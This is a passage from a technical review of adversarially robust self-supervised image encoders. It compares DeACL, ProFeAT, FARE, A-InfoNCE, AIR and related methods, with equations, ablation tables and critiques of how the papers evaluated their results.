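| Projection head added | 42.48 | 50.60 | 78.80 |
| Contrastive term added | 34.18 | 39.32 | 72.19 |
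| KL divergence instead of cosine similarity | 10.55 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Every AutoAttack figure in the table is a whole number of 1,024ths (45.31% is 464 out of 1,024), so the test very likely used 1,024 images instead of the full 10,000. That would also explain why the network trained with KL divergence scored higher under AutoAttack than on clean images, which is impossible when both tests use the same images. With 1,024 images, chance moves a figure of this size by about 1.5 points, and most of the effects in the table are far larger. The drop from the projection head is the smallest, but PGD and clean accuracy fell too.

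A weight decay of $10^{-6}$, the value used in RoCL and ACL, lowers robustness by more than ten points and slightly raises clean accuracy. Supervised adversarial training is also sensitive to weight decay. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of its training tricks, which found that weight decay mattered more than most of the tricks other papers had proposed and that $5 \times 10^{-4}$ worked best on CIFAR-10.

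Strong augmentation does the most damage when applied to the attacked images, where it removes almost all of the robustness but hardly changes clean accuracy. This fits Luo and colleagues' account of why strong augmentation hurts robustness. Their account can't be the whole explanation, though, because ACL uses strong augmentation on all its views and is still fairly robust. Strong augmentation of clean images has no obvious purpose in the second stage, since the teacher has already learned to ignore cropping and recoloring.

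The contrastive term is also unnecessary. DeACL's student has a different target for every image, so it can't satisfy the loss with a constant output. Adding negatives only pushes images apart, including images of the same class.

These results suggest that the second stage behaves like supervised adversarial training with vectors for labels. It works best with the same weight decay and weak augmentation, and without contrastive components, and a loss modeled on TRADES beats one modeled on Mądry's. KL divergence is the exception, since it works in TRADES but fails here. However, KL divergence is meant for probability distributions, which representations are not, while cosine similarity applies to any pair of vectors.

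Zhang and colleagues also link DeACL to semi-supervised methods such as UAT++, where a non-robust network likewise supplies the targets. Those methods do this to enlarge the training set, whereas DeACL uses the same images in both stages.

### ProFeAT: leaving the student room to differ

DeACL gains little from a larger network. When Addepalli and colleagues moved it from a ResNet-18 to a wide 34-layer ResNet, its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 48.15% to 48.85%, a much smaller gain than TRADES showed. They attribute this to a mismatch between the goals of the teacher, which has learned to tell every image from every other, and the student, which has to separate classes under attack. A larger student can copy the teacher's vectors more closely, but it then also copies more of the teacher's specialization in individual images.

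Their experiments without attacks support this. On CIFAR-100, a student of a SimCLR teacher had clean accuracy about six points below the teacher's (64.90% versus 70.85%). A student of a supervised teacher, whose training objective matches the final task, was less than half a point below its teacher (80.40% versus 80.86%). The supervised teacher's higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because when a supervised teacher was deliberately undertrained to 69.96%, its student reached 71.73%.

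ProFeAT (Projected Feature Adversarial Training) adds a projection head to the student and makes part of the comparison with the teacher after that head. The layers closest to the loss become the most specialized, which is also why SimCLR discards its head. In the test without attacks, adding a head raised the student's accuracy from 64.90% to 73.14%, above the teacher's. The head learned to match the teacher, which left the encoder free to develop a different representation. The head's output had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the teacher's vector, compared with only 0.19 for the representation before the head. A classifier trained on the head's output reached just 64.67% accuracy.

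The full method takes the head $g$ that SimCLR trained with the teacher, freezes it, and places it on both networks. If $T$ is the teacher's encoder, $S$ the student's and $\tilde{x}$ the attacked image, the loss is the average of two copies of DeACL's loss, one before the head and one after it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(T(x), S(x)\big) + \beta \cos\big(S(x), S(\tilde{x})\big) + \cos\big(g(T(x)), g(S(x))\big) + \beta \cos\big(g(S(x)), g(S(\tilde{x}))\big)\Big]$$

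The weight $\beta$ is 8. Imitating the teacher only after the head and requiring stability only before it failed, with 59.72% clean accuracy and 1.38% under attack. In principle, this arrangement should have worked best, because users keep the representation from before the head. Changing $\beta$ did not help, since low values left the network vulnerable to attack and high values made its outputs collapse.

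The attack also works in both places. It lowers the similarity between the student and the teacher after the head, and between the student's attacked and clean outputs before it:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \cos\big(g(T(x)), g(S(x'))\big) + \cos\big(S(x), S(x')\big)$$

Finally, the teacher receives each image with only small shifts and flips, while the student's version also undergoes AutoAugment. AutoAugment is a set of stronger changes, such as rotations and color shifts, chosen by an automatic search.

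Adding the parts to DeACL one by one, on CIFAR-100 with the wide ResNet, shows that they do different jobs:

| Parts added to DeACL | Accuracy under GAMA (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.66 | 52.90 |
| Head | 25.04 | 57.66 |
| AutoAugment | 27.13 | 52.83 |
| Head and AutoAugment | 26.89 | 62.01 |
| AutoAugment and new attack | 27.86 | 55.35 |
| All three (ProFeAT) | 27.41 | 61.05 |

The head raises clean accuracy by five to nine points and barely affects robustness. AutoAugment provides nearly all of the gain in robustness. The new attack makes little difference once the head and AutoAugment are in place.

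Addepalli and colleagues argue that the teacher should see weakly altered images because they give better supervision, but their own results suggest this matters little. When both networks received the same AutoAugment version of each image, accuracy was 27.21% under attack and 60.76% on clean images, within a third of a percentage point of the default.

AutoAugment's benefit seems to contradict DeACL's results with strong augmentation, but the augmentations differ. SimCLR's crops can reduce an image to a small patch, while ProFeAT shifts the image by only a few pixels and leaves most of the object in view. The networks and datasets also differ, and a wide network has more capacity to learn from varied images.

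### Results on larger networks

With SLF, ProFeAT's advantage over DeACL depends heavily on network size. Addepalli and colleagues reran DeACL with the same teacher that ProFeAT uses. Each table cell gives AutoAttack accuracy, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Network and dataset | DeACL | ProFeAT | TRADES, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.15 / 80.05 | 47.02 / 81.68 | 47.60 / 83.74 |
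| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 21.91 / 51.53 | 22.61 / 53.47 | 23.14 / 59.07 |
| Wide ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 48.85 / 83.83 | 51.95 / 87.62 | 51.59 / 85.50 |
| Wide ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 23.82 / 52.92 | 26.81 / 61.08 | 25.72 / 59.87 |

On the small network, ProFeAT loses about a point of robustness but gains 1.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it improves slightly on both measures on CIFAR-100. On the wide network, it gains three points of robustness on both datasets and eight points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. It also slightly outperforms TRADES there, without using labels for the encoder. These gains aren't noise, since ProFeAT's spread over three runs on the wide network was at most 0.2 points.

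The ranking reverses under PGD. On CIFAR-10 with the wide network, DeACL had 57.09% PGD accuracy and ProFeAT had 54.50%. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers DeACL's accuracy by more than eight points and ProFeAT's by 2.5. AdvCL showed the same sign of gradient masking. DeACL's gap was under five points in the ResNet-18 rerun but almost nine in the original paper. Part of the gap in the original paper may come from its small AutoAttack sample.

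A nearest-neighbor test supports the idea that DeACL's representation contains class information that a linear classifier misses. On CIFAR-10 with the wide network, assigning each image the most common class among its ten nearest neighbors gave DeACL 87.00% clean accuracy, compared with 83.60% for a linear classifier. ProFeAT reached about 87.4% with both methods. DeACL's classes thus form local groups that a linear boundary separates poorly, and ProFeAT mostly removes that problem.

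ProFeAT also outperformed DeACL on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With an ImageNet-trained teacher, the transformer reached 65.08% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 21.52% under AutoAttack, which was lower than ProFeAT's result with the much smaller ResNet-18.

The benefit carries over to new datasets. With a wide encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a linear classifier trained on clean STL-10 images, ProFeAT reached 31.65% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 28.43% for DeACL and 30.49% for a supervised encoder. After 25 epochs of adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF), ProFeAT's lead over DeACL in clean accuracy grew to more than 12 points.

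### Why the two papers disagree about the projection head

Zhang and colleagues found that using a projection head in the second stage hurts performance, but Addepalli and colleagues made one central to their method. Several differences between the experiments could explain this disagreement, and neither group isolated the head's effect in the other's setting.

Model size is the most likely reason. DeACL's test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while ProFeAT's ablations used a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. If a projection head helps by preventing overfitting to the teacher's task, it should help most where the student is large enough to overfit and where imitating the teacher reduces accuracy the most. In DeACL's original setting, even the complete ProFeAT method was less robust than DeACL.

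The design of the head also matters a great deal. In versions of ProFeAT that differed only in this respect, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranged from 40.43% to 63.07%:

| Head on the student | Head on the teacher | Accuracy under GAMA (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.86 | 55.35 |
| New, trainable | None | 26.57 | 63.07 |
| From SimCLR, frozen | None | 22.23 | 40.43 |
| New, trainable, shared with teacher | The same | 27.23 | 53.43 |
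| From SimCLR, frozen | The same | 27.41 | 61.05 |

A shared trainable head fails because it can minimize the loss by giving the same output for every input. A head with a single linear layer did not help either. The DeACL paper gives few details of the head it tested, so the head's design may have contributed to the poor result.

The difference in what the two groups measured matters less. A head mostly improves clean accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues were mainly concerned with robustness, but in their test adding a head lowered clean accuracy too. The papers agree more about robustness than they seem to, since every version with a head in the table above is less robust than the version without one.

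### Choosing a teacher

Because the second stage needs only a vector for each image, any self-supervised encoder can be the teacher. Zhang and colleagues compared five, all with the same second stage on CIFAR-10:

| Teacher | AutoAttack (%) | PGD (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 46.29 | 53.97 | 80.56 |
| SimCLR | 45.31 | 53.95 | 80.17 |
| BYOL | 44.14 | 52.42 | 80.89 |
| VICReg | 43.65 | 50.56 | 82.10 |
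| Barlow Twins | 41.31 | 50.47 | 80.88 |

Of the five teachers, only MoCo v2 and SimCLR use negatives. VICReg and Barlow Twins prevent collapse by making the dimensions of the representation carry different information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contrastive teachers tend to give more robust students, possibly with slightly lower clean accuracy. The one-point gaps under AutoAttack could be due to chance, but the teachers rank in the same order under PGD.

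The pattern did not hold in ProFeAT's setting. With a trainable head on the student and CIFAR-100, Addepalli and colleagues measured 26.82% under GAMA with a BYOL teacher and 26.69% with SimSiam, neither of which uses negatives. SimCLR gave 26.13% with default settings and 26.57% after tuning, and MoCo v3 gave 26.65%. Barlow Twins was again the worst at 24.48%, and DINO, which also uses no negatives, gave 24.80%. They warn against reading the table as a ranking because they tuned only SimCLR, but the use of negatives doesn't seem to determine how good a teacher is.

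Training the teacher for longer has a clearer effect. As SimCLR pretraining went from 100 epochs to 1,000, the non-robust teacher's clean accuracy rose from 55.73% to 70.85%, and the ProFeAT student's accuracy under attack rose from 20.86% to 27.41%. Most of that gain came by epoch 500.

### Hardening an encoder that already exists

If the first stage can be any ordinary pretraining, the second stage can start from an existing encoder. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) applies DeACL's second stage, with the same weight of 2, to an encoder pretrained by others. This matters for large encoders, which few groups could afford to train adversarially from scratch.

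Much of the recent work builds on a similar method called FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues developed in 2024 for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. FARE freezes a copy of the encoder and fine-tunes the original to keep attacked images close to the frozen copy's clean vectors:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \big\| f_\theta(x + \delta) - f_{\mathrm{orig}}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

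This is close to the simpler loss that was less robust in DeACL's ablation, but it uses Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. Its practical advantage is that the new vectors stay close to the old ones, so classifiers and language models built on the old encoder also work with the new one. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) contrasts FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method for CLIP that needs the correct class of every training image. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the two kinds of training, so it also needs labels.

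*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) extended FARE to image tokenizers. These networks turn a picture into a sequence of vectors and replace each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so that a language model can process the picture like text. A small shift near the border between two entries can change the code. The attack therefore pushes the vectors away from their clean values before they are replaced, and the fine-tuning pulls them back. The fine-tuning takes one pass through ImageNet without labels and leaves the codebook and everything built on it unchanged.

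They then attacked the whole system with AutoAttack, using labels. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, a classifier built on the original TiTok tokenizer had 93.6% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255. After fine-tuning with a budget of 8/255, its clean accuracy was 89.6% and its accuracy under the same attack was 48.8%. On all of ImageNet, with another tokenizer called UniTok, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy more, from 67.3% to 58.3%, and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 23.6%. A smaller training budget of 4/255 kept clean accuracy at 66.9%, but accuracy under attack reached only 10.5%. None of these figures is directly comparable with DeACL's, because the test budget is half the one common on CIFAR.

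It remains unclear which images are best for fine-tuning. The tokenizers fine-tuned on ImageNet worked well even on other datasets. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies FARE to the encoders of world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. It reports that fine-tuning on images from the task itself worked better than using ImageNet.

### Defenses that depend on what the attacker knows

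Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, leave the encoder's weights alone. They work with DINOv2, a family of large transformers that Meta trained without labels. A transformer processes an image as a sequence of vectors called tokens, and the method appends ten extra ones, $r$, which it learns by maximizing

$$\cos\big(f([r, x]),\, f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r, x^{\mathrm{adv}}]),\, f(x)\big)$$

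The original model is again the teacher. With so few parameters to learn, training converges in about 200 steps on 1,600 unlabeled images. For the base-size model, accuracy on ImageNet images attacked with AutoAttack rose from 0.9% to 46.4%, and clean accuracy fell only from 83.4% to 83.1%.

But the attacks in both training and testing target the original model without the extra tokens. Pulfer and colleagues call this a white-box test because the attacker knows the model's weights, although the term usually implies that the attacker knows the tokens too. They assume the tokens stay secret but acknowledge that an attacker could quickly train similar ones and use them to build a better attack. The 46.4% therefore measures how well the modified model resists attacks made against the public one, and it may fall a long way against an attacker who has the tokens.

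The same caution applies to ZePAD, the method that Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, propose. It also starts from public self-supervised encoders, but it needs labels. ZePAD fine-tunes two of them on attacked images, with a classification loss plus a term that keeps the distances between attacked images similar to those between clean ones. It trains a third encoder on clean local data only. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the three vote with weights that grow steeply with confidence. If $m$ is the highest class probability that a classifier assigns, its vote counts in proportion to

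$$c = m\, e^{3(m - 0.5)}$$

A classifier that is 90% sure gets about six times the weight of one that is 50% sure. The idea is that the clean encoder will be the most confident on clean images and the fine-tuned encoders on attacked images.

Lei and colleagues use five attacks, including universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to any image. The attacker computes them from a public encoder, with a budget of 10/255 and without knowing the final task. Across eleven encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 22.41% to 78.27%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. Encoders fine-tuned once on CIFAR-10 were also more robust on other tasks. For example, accuracy on attacked traffic signs rose from 17.22% to 55.00%.

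These figures are much higher than DeACL's because the threat is much weaker. Even in the test that Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker knows which public encoders the defender started from but does not attack the finished system. In their ablation on a dataset of animal photographs, an undefended DINO encoder had 35.46% accuracy under attack, and the full method had 74.71%. The three-encoder vote without adversarial fine-tuning reached 59.40%, so more than half of the improvement came from adding encoders that the attacker had not targeted.

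## Changes to the loss: asymmetric InfoNCE and invariance regularization

DeACL and its successors rebuild the whole training procedure. Two other methods keep an existing procedure, such as RoCL or ACL, and change only how attacked views enter its loss. Asymmetric InfoNCE (A-InfoNCE) treats attacked views differently from other positives and negatives. Adversarial invariant regularization (AIR) adds a penalty when an image's similarity to its own views varies with the random cropping and recoloring. Both improve clean accuracy more reliably than robustness.

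### The conflict between attacked views and other images

RoCL and AdvCL use an attacked view as a positive, although the attack has moved its representation toward those of other images. Training therefore pulls the clean view toward an attacked view that lies near another image, while also pushing the clean view away from that image. Yu and colleagues, who proposed A-InfoNCE, call this conflict *identity confusion*.

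Suppose an attack leaves a view of a truck at cosine 0.3 with its clean version and 0.7 with a frog. If the clean truck moves toward the attacked one, it tends to move toward the frog as well. If the attacked truck moves toward the clean one, it leaves the frog behind and there is no conflict. The ordinary loss moves both equally. A-InfoNCE makes the movement adjustable:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\lambda^p_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\lambda^p_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z_i, z_j)/\tau) + \sum_{k \in N} \lambda^n_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

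The weights $\lambda^p$ and $\lambda^n$ set how much each positive and negative counts, and $\alpha$ sets how far each member of a pair moves. With all weights at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the loss is in effect ordinary InfoNCE.

### Attacked views as weaker positives

The adjustable similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z_i, z_j) = \alpha\, \mathrm{sim}\big(z_i, \mathrm{sg}(z_j)\big) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{sim}\big(\mathrm{sg}(z_i), z_j\big)$$

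Here $z_i$ comes from the clean view, $z_j$ comes from the attacked view, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient, which treats a vector as fixed. Changing $\alpha$ changes the gradient but not the value. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the pull on the attacked view is four times as strong as that on the clean view. Pairs of clean views still use the symmetric version.

In 200-epoch runs of CoreACL, the stripped-down version of AdvCL, values of $\alpha$ below 0.5 improved both clean and PGD accuracy, though performance began to drop when $\alpha$ fell below 0.2. At $\alpha = 1$, where only the clean view moves, the model mapped all images to a single point. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation of identity confusion, but it is weak confirmation because at $\alpha = 1$ the loss also stops pulling attacked views back toward clean ones.

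As the encoder becomes more robust, attacked views stay closer to their own image and the conflict fades. Yu and colleagues therefore also tried raising $\alpha$ during training:

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\min} + (d_{\max} - d)\, \frac{0.5 - \alpha_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

The distance $d$ between an image's representation and that of its attacked version is measured on the fly, and $d_{\max}$ is its average over the first epochs. With CoreACL on CIFAR-10 and a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF), 400 epochs of pretraining gave:

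| Method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoreACL | 78.90 | 50.27 |
| With fixed $\alpha$ | 81.29 | 50.24 |
| With rising $\alpha$ | 79.46 | 51.37 |
| With rising $\alpha$ and hard negatives | 81.19 | 51.31 |
| Full AdvCL | 81.35 | 51.00 |

A fixed $\alpha$ adds 2.4 points of clean accuracy but does not improve robustness. A rising $\alpha$ adds about a point of PGD accuracy but loses most of the gain in clean accuracy. With hard negatives added, the new loss matches AdvCL without pseudo-labels or a high-frequency view.

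### Attacked views as hard negatives

An attacked truck image whose embedding is close to a frog's is also a hard negative for the frog. The second form of A-InfoNCE pushes such pairs apart harder by giving each negative the weight $w_{ik} = \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.5$, a negative at cosine similarity 0.7 normally contributes 3.3 times as much to the denominator as one at 0.1. The extra weight raises this ratio to 11.

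This creates a new problem, because some of the most similar negatives are pictures of the same class. In a CIFAR-10 batch of 512 images, about 50 others show the same kind of object. A correction from earlier work on contrastive learning estimates their contribution from the positives and subtracts it. If $\pi$ is the share of images in the same class, the sum over negatives becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 - \pi} \left( \sum_{k \in N} w_{ik}\, e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau} - \pi\, \frac{|N|}{|P|} \sum_{j \in P} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau} \right)$$

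where $|P|$ and $|N|$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Nobody knows $\pi$ without labels, so it is a setting to choose. (The paper's final formula moves the subtraction into the weight $\lambda^p$. For $\pi = 0.1$, that weight turns negative as soon as there are more than nine negatives per positive, which can leave the logarithm undefined. The correction presumably belongs in the denominator only.)

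The two parts work better together than separately. When added to AdvCL, the extra weights alone raised PGD accuracy under SLF from 51.00% to 51.61%. The correction alone lowered it to 50.01% and cut clean accuracy by more than four points. Using both raised PGD accuracy to 52.96%, although the paper's main comparison lists 52.61% for what seems to be the same model.

### Gains on RoCL and AdvCL

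Yu and colleagues replaced the loss in RoCL and AdvCL and kept nearly all other settings. On CIFAR-10 they measured the following, with clean accuracy first in each cell and PGD accuracy second, in percent:

| Pretraining | SLF | ALF | AFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 83.84 / 38.98 | 79.23 / 47.82 | 77.83 / 50.54 |
| With weaker positives | 87.63 / 41.46 | 84.15 / 50.08 | 78.97 / 50.29 |
| With hard negatives | 84.14 / 40.00 | 79.40 / 48.31 | 78.84 / 51.73 |
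| With both | 85.69 / 42.96 | 81.91 / 50.90 | 80.06 / 52.95 |
| AdvCL | 81.35 / 51.00 | 79.24 / 52.38 | 83.67 / 53.35 |
| With weaker positives | 82.37 / 52.33 | 80.05 / 53.22 | 84.12 / 53.56 |
| With hard negatives | 81.34 / 52.61 | 78.69 / 53.20 | 83.44 / 54.07 |
| With both | 83.15 / 52.65 | 80.41 / 53.19 | 83.93 / 53.74 |

RoCL gained more than AdvCL. Its PGD accuracy under SLF rose by four points, compared with 1.7 for AdvCL. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 4.1 points for RoCL and 1.1 for AdvCL. For AdvCL encoders transferred from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, the combined loss raised clean accuracy under SLF by 2.7 points but slightly lowered PGD accuracy.

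These comparisons have no repeated runs or error bars, but the gains can be judged against how much the baselines vary between papers. Three groups report PGD accuracy for RoCL under SLF between 38.98% and 40.27%, a much narrower range than the four-point gain. With an attacked linear classifier (ALF), the new loss adds only three points, while Fan and colleagues' figure for RoCL is almost five points below the one here. After full fine-tuning (AFF), the combined loss improves AdvCL by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference between the two groups' AdvCL results.

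AdvCL's PGD accuracy is also a poor guide to its robustness. When Xu and colleagues, who also retested the published DynACL encoders, reran AdvCL with Yu and colleagues' code, A-InfoNCE raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 42.58% to 42.68%, while clean accuracy rose from 80.78% to 83.18%. For AdvCL, then, the new loss seems to improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness. The rerun did not include RoCL, where the PGD gains were larger.

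### Content, style and the causal argument for AIR

Xu and colleagues based AIR on a causal model in which an image has content, such as a truck, and style, such as its framing and colors. Content and style are independent, and only content determines the class. Random cropping and recoloring change the style, so they shouldn't change the encoder's representation of the image.

Pretraining has no class labels, so each image's identity serves as its label. Identity is a finer label than class, just as "this particular truck" is finer than "truck". If the encoder's prediction of identity doesn't depend on style, its prediction of class won't either. Xu and colleagues prove this for attacked images too, but they assume that the prediction of identity is exactly independent of style for every image within the attack budget.

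The assumption that cropping changes only style is an approximation, because a tight crop that shows only a tire loses some of the image's content. The mild crops that DynACL uses late in training fit this assumption better than ACL's crops do.

### The standard and the adversarial regularizer

For each original image $x$ in a batch $B$, let $x^1$ and $x^2$ be its two augmented views. The standard regularizer, which Mitrovic and colleagues had introduced for ordinary contrastive learning, compares how similar the image is to each of them:

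$$P_u(x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_x, z_{x^u})/\tau)}{\sum_{x_k \in B} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_{x_k}, z_{x_k^u})/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{std}} = \sum_{x \in B} P_1(x) \log \frac{P_1(x)}{P_2(x)}$$

The denominator adds up each image's similarity to its own view, so $P_u(x)$ is the image's share of the batch total. Suppose a batch contains only a truck and a frog, and $\tau = 0.5$. If their cosines with their first views are 0.9 and 0.7, the shares are 0.60 and 0.40. If the cosines with their second views are 0.5 and 0.7, the shares are reversed and the penalty is 0.08. If the second cosines are 0.7 and 0.5, the shares match and the penalty is zero, even though both images are less similar to their second views than to their first. The regularizer penalizes only differences in the shares across augmentations, so the contrastive loss is still needed to bring the views together.

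The adversarial regularizer brings in the attacked views $\tilde{x}^1$ and $\tilde{x}^2$. It uses two shares of the same form. $Q_u(x)$ comes from the similarity between the original image and the attacked view, and $R_u(x)$ from the similarity between the attacked view and its clean version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \sum_{x \in B} Q_1(x) R_1(x) \log \frac{Q_1(x) R_1(x)}{Q_2(x) R_2(x)}$$

Training minimizes the base method's loss plus $\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{std}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, with both weights set to 0.5. AIR adds the link between clean and attacked views that ACL lacks. It also brings the uncropped image into training, which may matter on its own, since attacking the uncropped image was the most effective part of AdvCL. Xu and colleagues did not test the simpler option of adding the original image as another positive.

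There is also a discrepancy in the code that ICLR Blogposts gives for AIR. PyTorch's function for the KL divergence expects the logarithms of one set of shares, and the code passes the shares themselves. For the standard regularizer, the result is

$$\sum_{x \in B} P_2(x) \log P_2(x) - \sum_{x \in B} P_1(x) P_2(x)$$

In a batch of 512 images the second sum is close to zero, so the term mainly makes every image about equally similar to its own second view. The adversarial regularizer has the same error. If the experiments ran on this code, the measured gains are still valid, but the formulas above don't describe what produced them.

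### Gains on ACL and DynACL

Xu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and tested with AutoAttack. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy and then clean accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset and method | SLF | SLF with AIR | AFF | AFF with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ACL | 37.39 / 78.27 | 38.89 / 80.03 | 49.42 / 82.14 | 49.84 / 82.42 |
| CIFAR-10, DynACL | 45.05 / 75.39 | 45.17 / 78.08 | 50.52 / 81.86 | 50.60 / 82.14 |
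| CIFAR-100, ACL | 15.78 / 45.70 | 16.14 / 49.75 | 24.16 / 56.68 | 25.27 / 57.79 |
| CIFAR-100, DynACL | 19.31 / 45.67 | 20.45 / 46.84 | 24.70 / 57.22 | 25.34 / 57.44 |
| STL-10, ACL | 35.80 / 67.90 | 36.94 / 68.91 | 43.21 / 72.55 | 43.75 / 72.84 |
| STL-10, DynACL | 46.49 / 69.59 | 47.66 / 72.30 | 45.64 / 72.14 | 48.10 / 73.10 |

Robustness rises in every row, usually by about a point or less, and clean accuracy under SLF rises by one to four points. AIR also raised DynACL's AutoAttack accuracy on 256-pixel images from Imagenette from 57.15% to 58.34%, and added half a point to DynACL++ on CIFAR-10.

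The reported standard deviations, mostly around 0.1, come from fine-tuning the same encoder three times. Pretraining ran once per setting, and results probably vary more between pretraining runs. Xu and colleagues' test of the two weights gives some idea of this variation. They pretrained ACL on CIFAR-10 with 16 combinations of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The four without the adversarial regularizer reached between 37.04% and 37.55% under AutoAttack, and the twelve with it reached between 38.24% and 38.89%. The ranges don't overlap, so a gain of about one point for ACL is very likely real. The 0.12-point gain for DynACL on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance.

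In the same test, nearly all the improvement came from the adversarial regularizer. Used alone with a weight of 0.5, it gave 38.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.96% on clean images. Adding the standard regularizer raised these figures by 0.2 and 0.1 points.

Even the real gains are small compared with the differences between papers' results for the same method. Fan and colleagues measured 39.13% for plain ACL on CIFAR-10, which is higher than the result for ACL with AIR here. On STL-10, Luo and colleagues' figure for ACL is 2.6 points below Xu and colleagues', a gap more than twice the size of AIR's gain. DynACL's published clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 77.41%, and against that figure AIR's gain shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.7.

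If AIR makes representations less dependent on style, it should help most on new datasets and corrupted images. When ACL was transferred from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 under SLF, AIR raised AutoAttack accuracy from 25.41% to 28.00% and clean accuracy from 56.53% to 61.91%. For DynACL, AIR improved robustness on the same transfer by 1.4 points, but by only 0.07 when an automatic method chose the fine-tuning settings, although clean accuracy still rose by 2.3 points. On mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AIR added 2.0 points to ACL and 2.7 to DynACL, almost exactly what it added on clean images, so the encoders are more accurate in general but show little sign of a special tolerance for corruption.

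Xu and colleagues also added AIR to AdvCL with A-InfoNCE, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.68% to 42.84% and clean accuracy from 83.18% to 83.99%.

### A direct link between ACL's two streams

A more recent method connects clean and attacked views in ACL with an ordinary contrastive term. Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues (2025), in *ASTrA*, keep ACL's clean and attacked losses and add a mixed one with weight 0.5:

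$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mixed}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^{\mathrm{clean}}, z_i^{\mathrm{adv}})/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^{\mathrm{clean}}, z_k^{\mathrm{adv}})/\tau)}$$

ASTrA also trains a second network to choose the attack strength for each image, but an ablation tests the mixed loss alone. After AFF, the mixed loss raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.27% to 50.04% on CIFAR-10, from 23.63% to 24.96% on CIFAR-100 and from 9.24% to 10.48% on 100 classes of ImageNet. The comparison gives one figure per setting. Its CIFAR-10 results for ACL are identical to those Fan and colleagues published in 2021, and ASTrA uses a different projection head, so the loss may not explain the whole gain.

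On STL-10 the reported gain is much larger, from 34.85% to 47.05%. Most of it comes from a weak baseline, since Xu and colleagues measured 43.21% for ACL after AFF.

This success is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that pulling clean and attacked views together does harm. They started from methods that already had a full-strength pull, while ACL has none, and in their tests a weak pull on the clean view worked better than no pull. An asymmetric version of the mixed loss would be the obvious next experiment for ACL.

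*3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar link between an uncropped image and its attacked version. Training collapsed when the link had its full weight from the start, so the method increases the weight gradually. It also replaces ACL with BYOL and drops dual batch normalization, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result is due to the loss.

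## What training costs and how the cost has been cut

Robust pretraining without labels is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports training times for several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and one graphics card. ACL took 42.8 hours, while supervised adversarial training took 5.2. Both spend most of their time generating attacks, but learning without labels also takes many more epochs. The main ways to save time are to keep attacks out of the long part of training, as DeACL does, or to train on fewer images, as Xu and colleagues (the group behind AIR) propose.

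### Counting passes

Training compute can be roughly estimated by counting how many times each image goes forward through the network and back. Each such pass gives the gradient for either an attack step or a weight update. SimCLR needs two passes per image, one for each view. ACL needs 14, or seven times as many: ten to attack both views for five steps, and four to update the network on two clean and two attacked views.

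RoCL attacks only one view, in seven steps, and Kim and colleagues train on three views, for a total of ten passes. AdvCL runs two attacks of five steps each. Fan and colleagues then use four views in the contrastive loss and a fifth for the pseudo-labels, which makes 15. The same count works for the other methods:

| Method | Attack passes | Update passes | Total | Relative to SimCLR |
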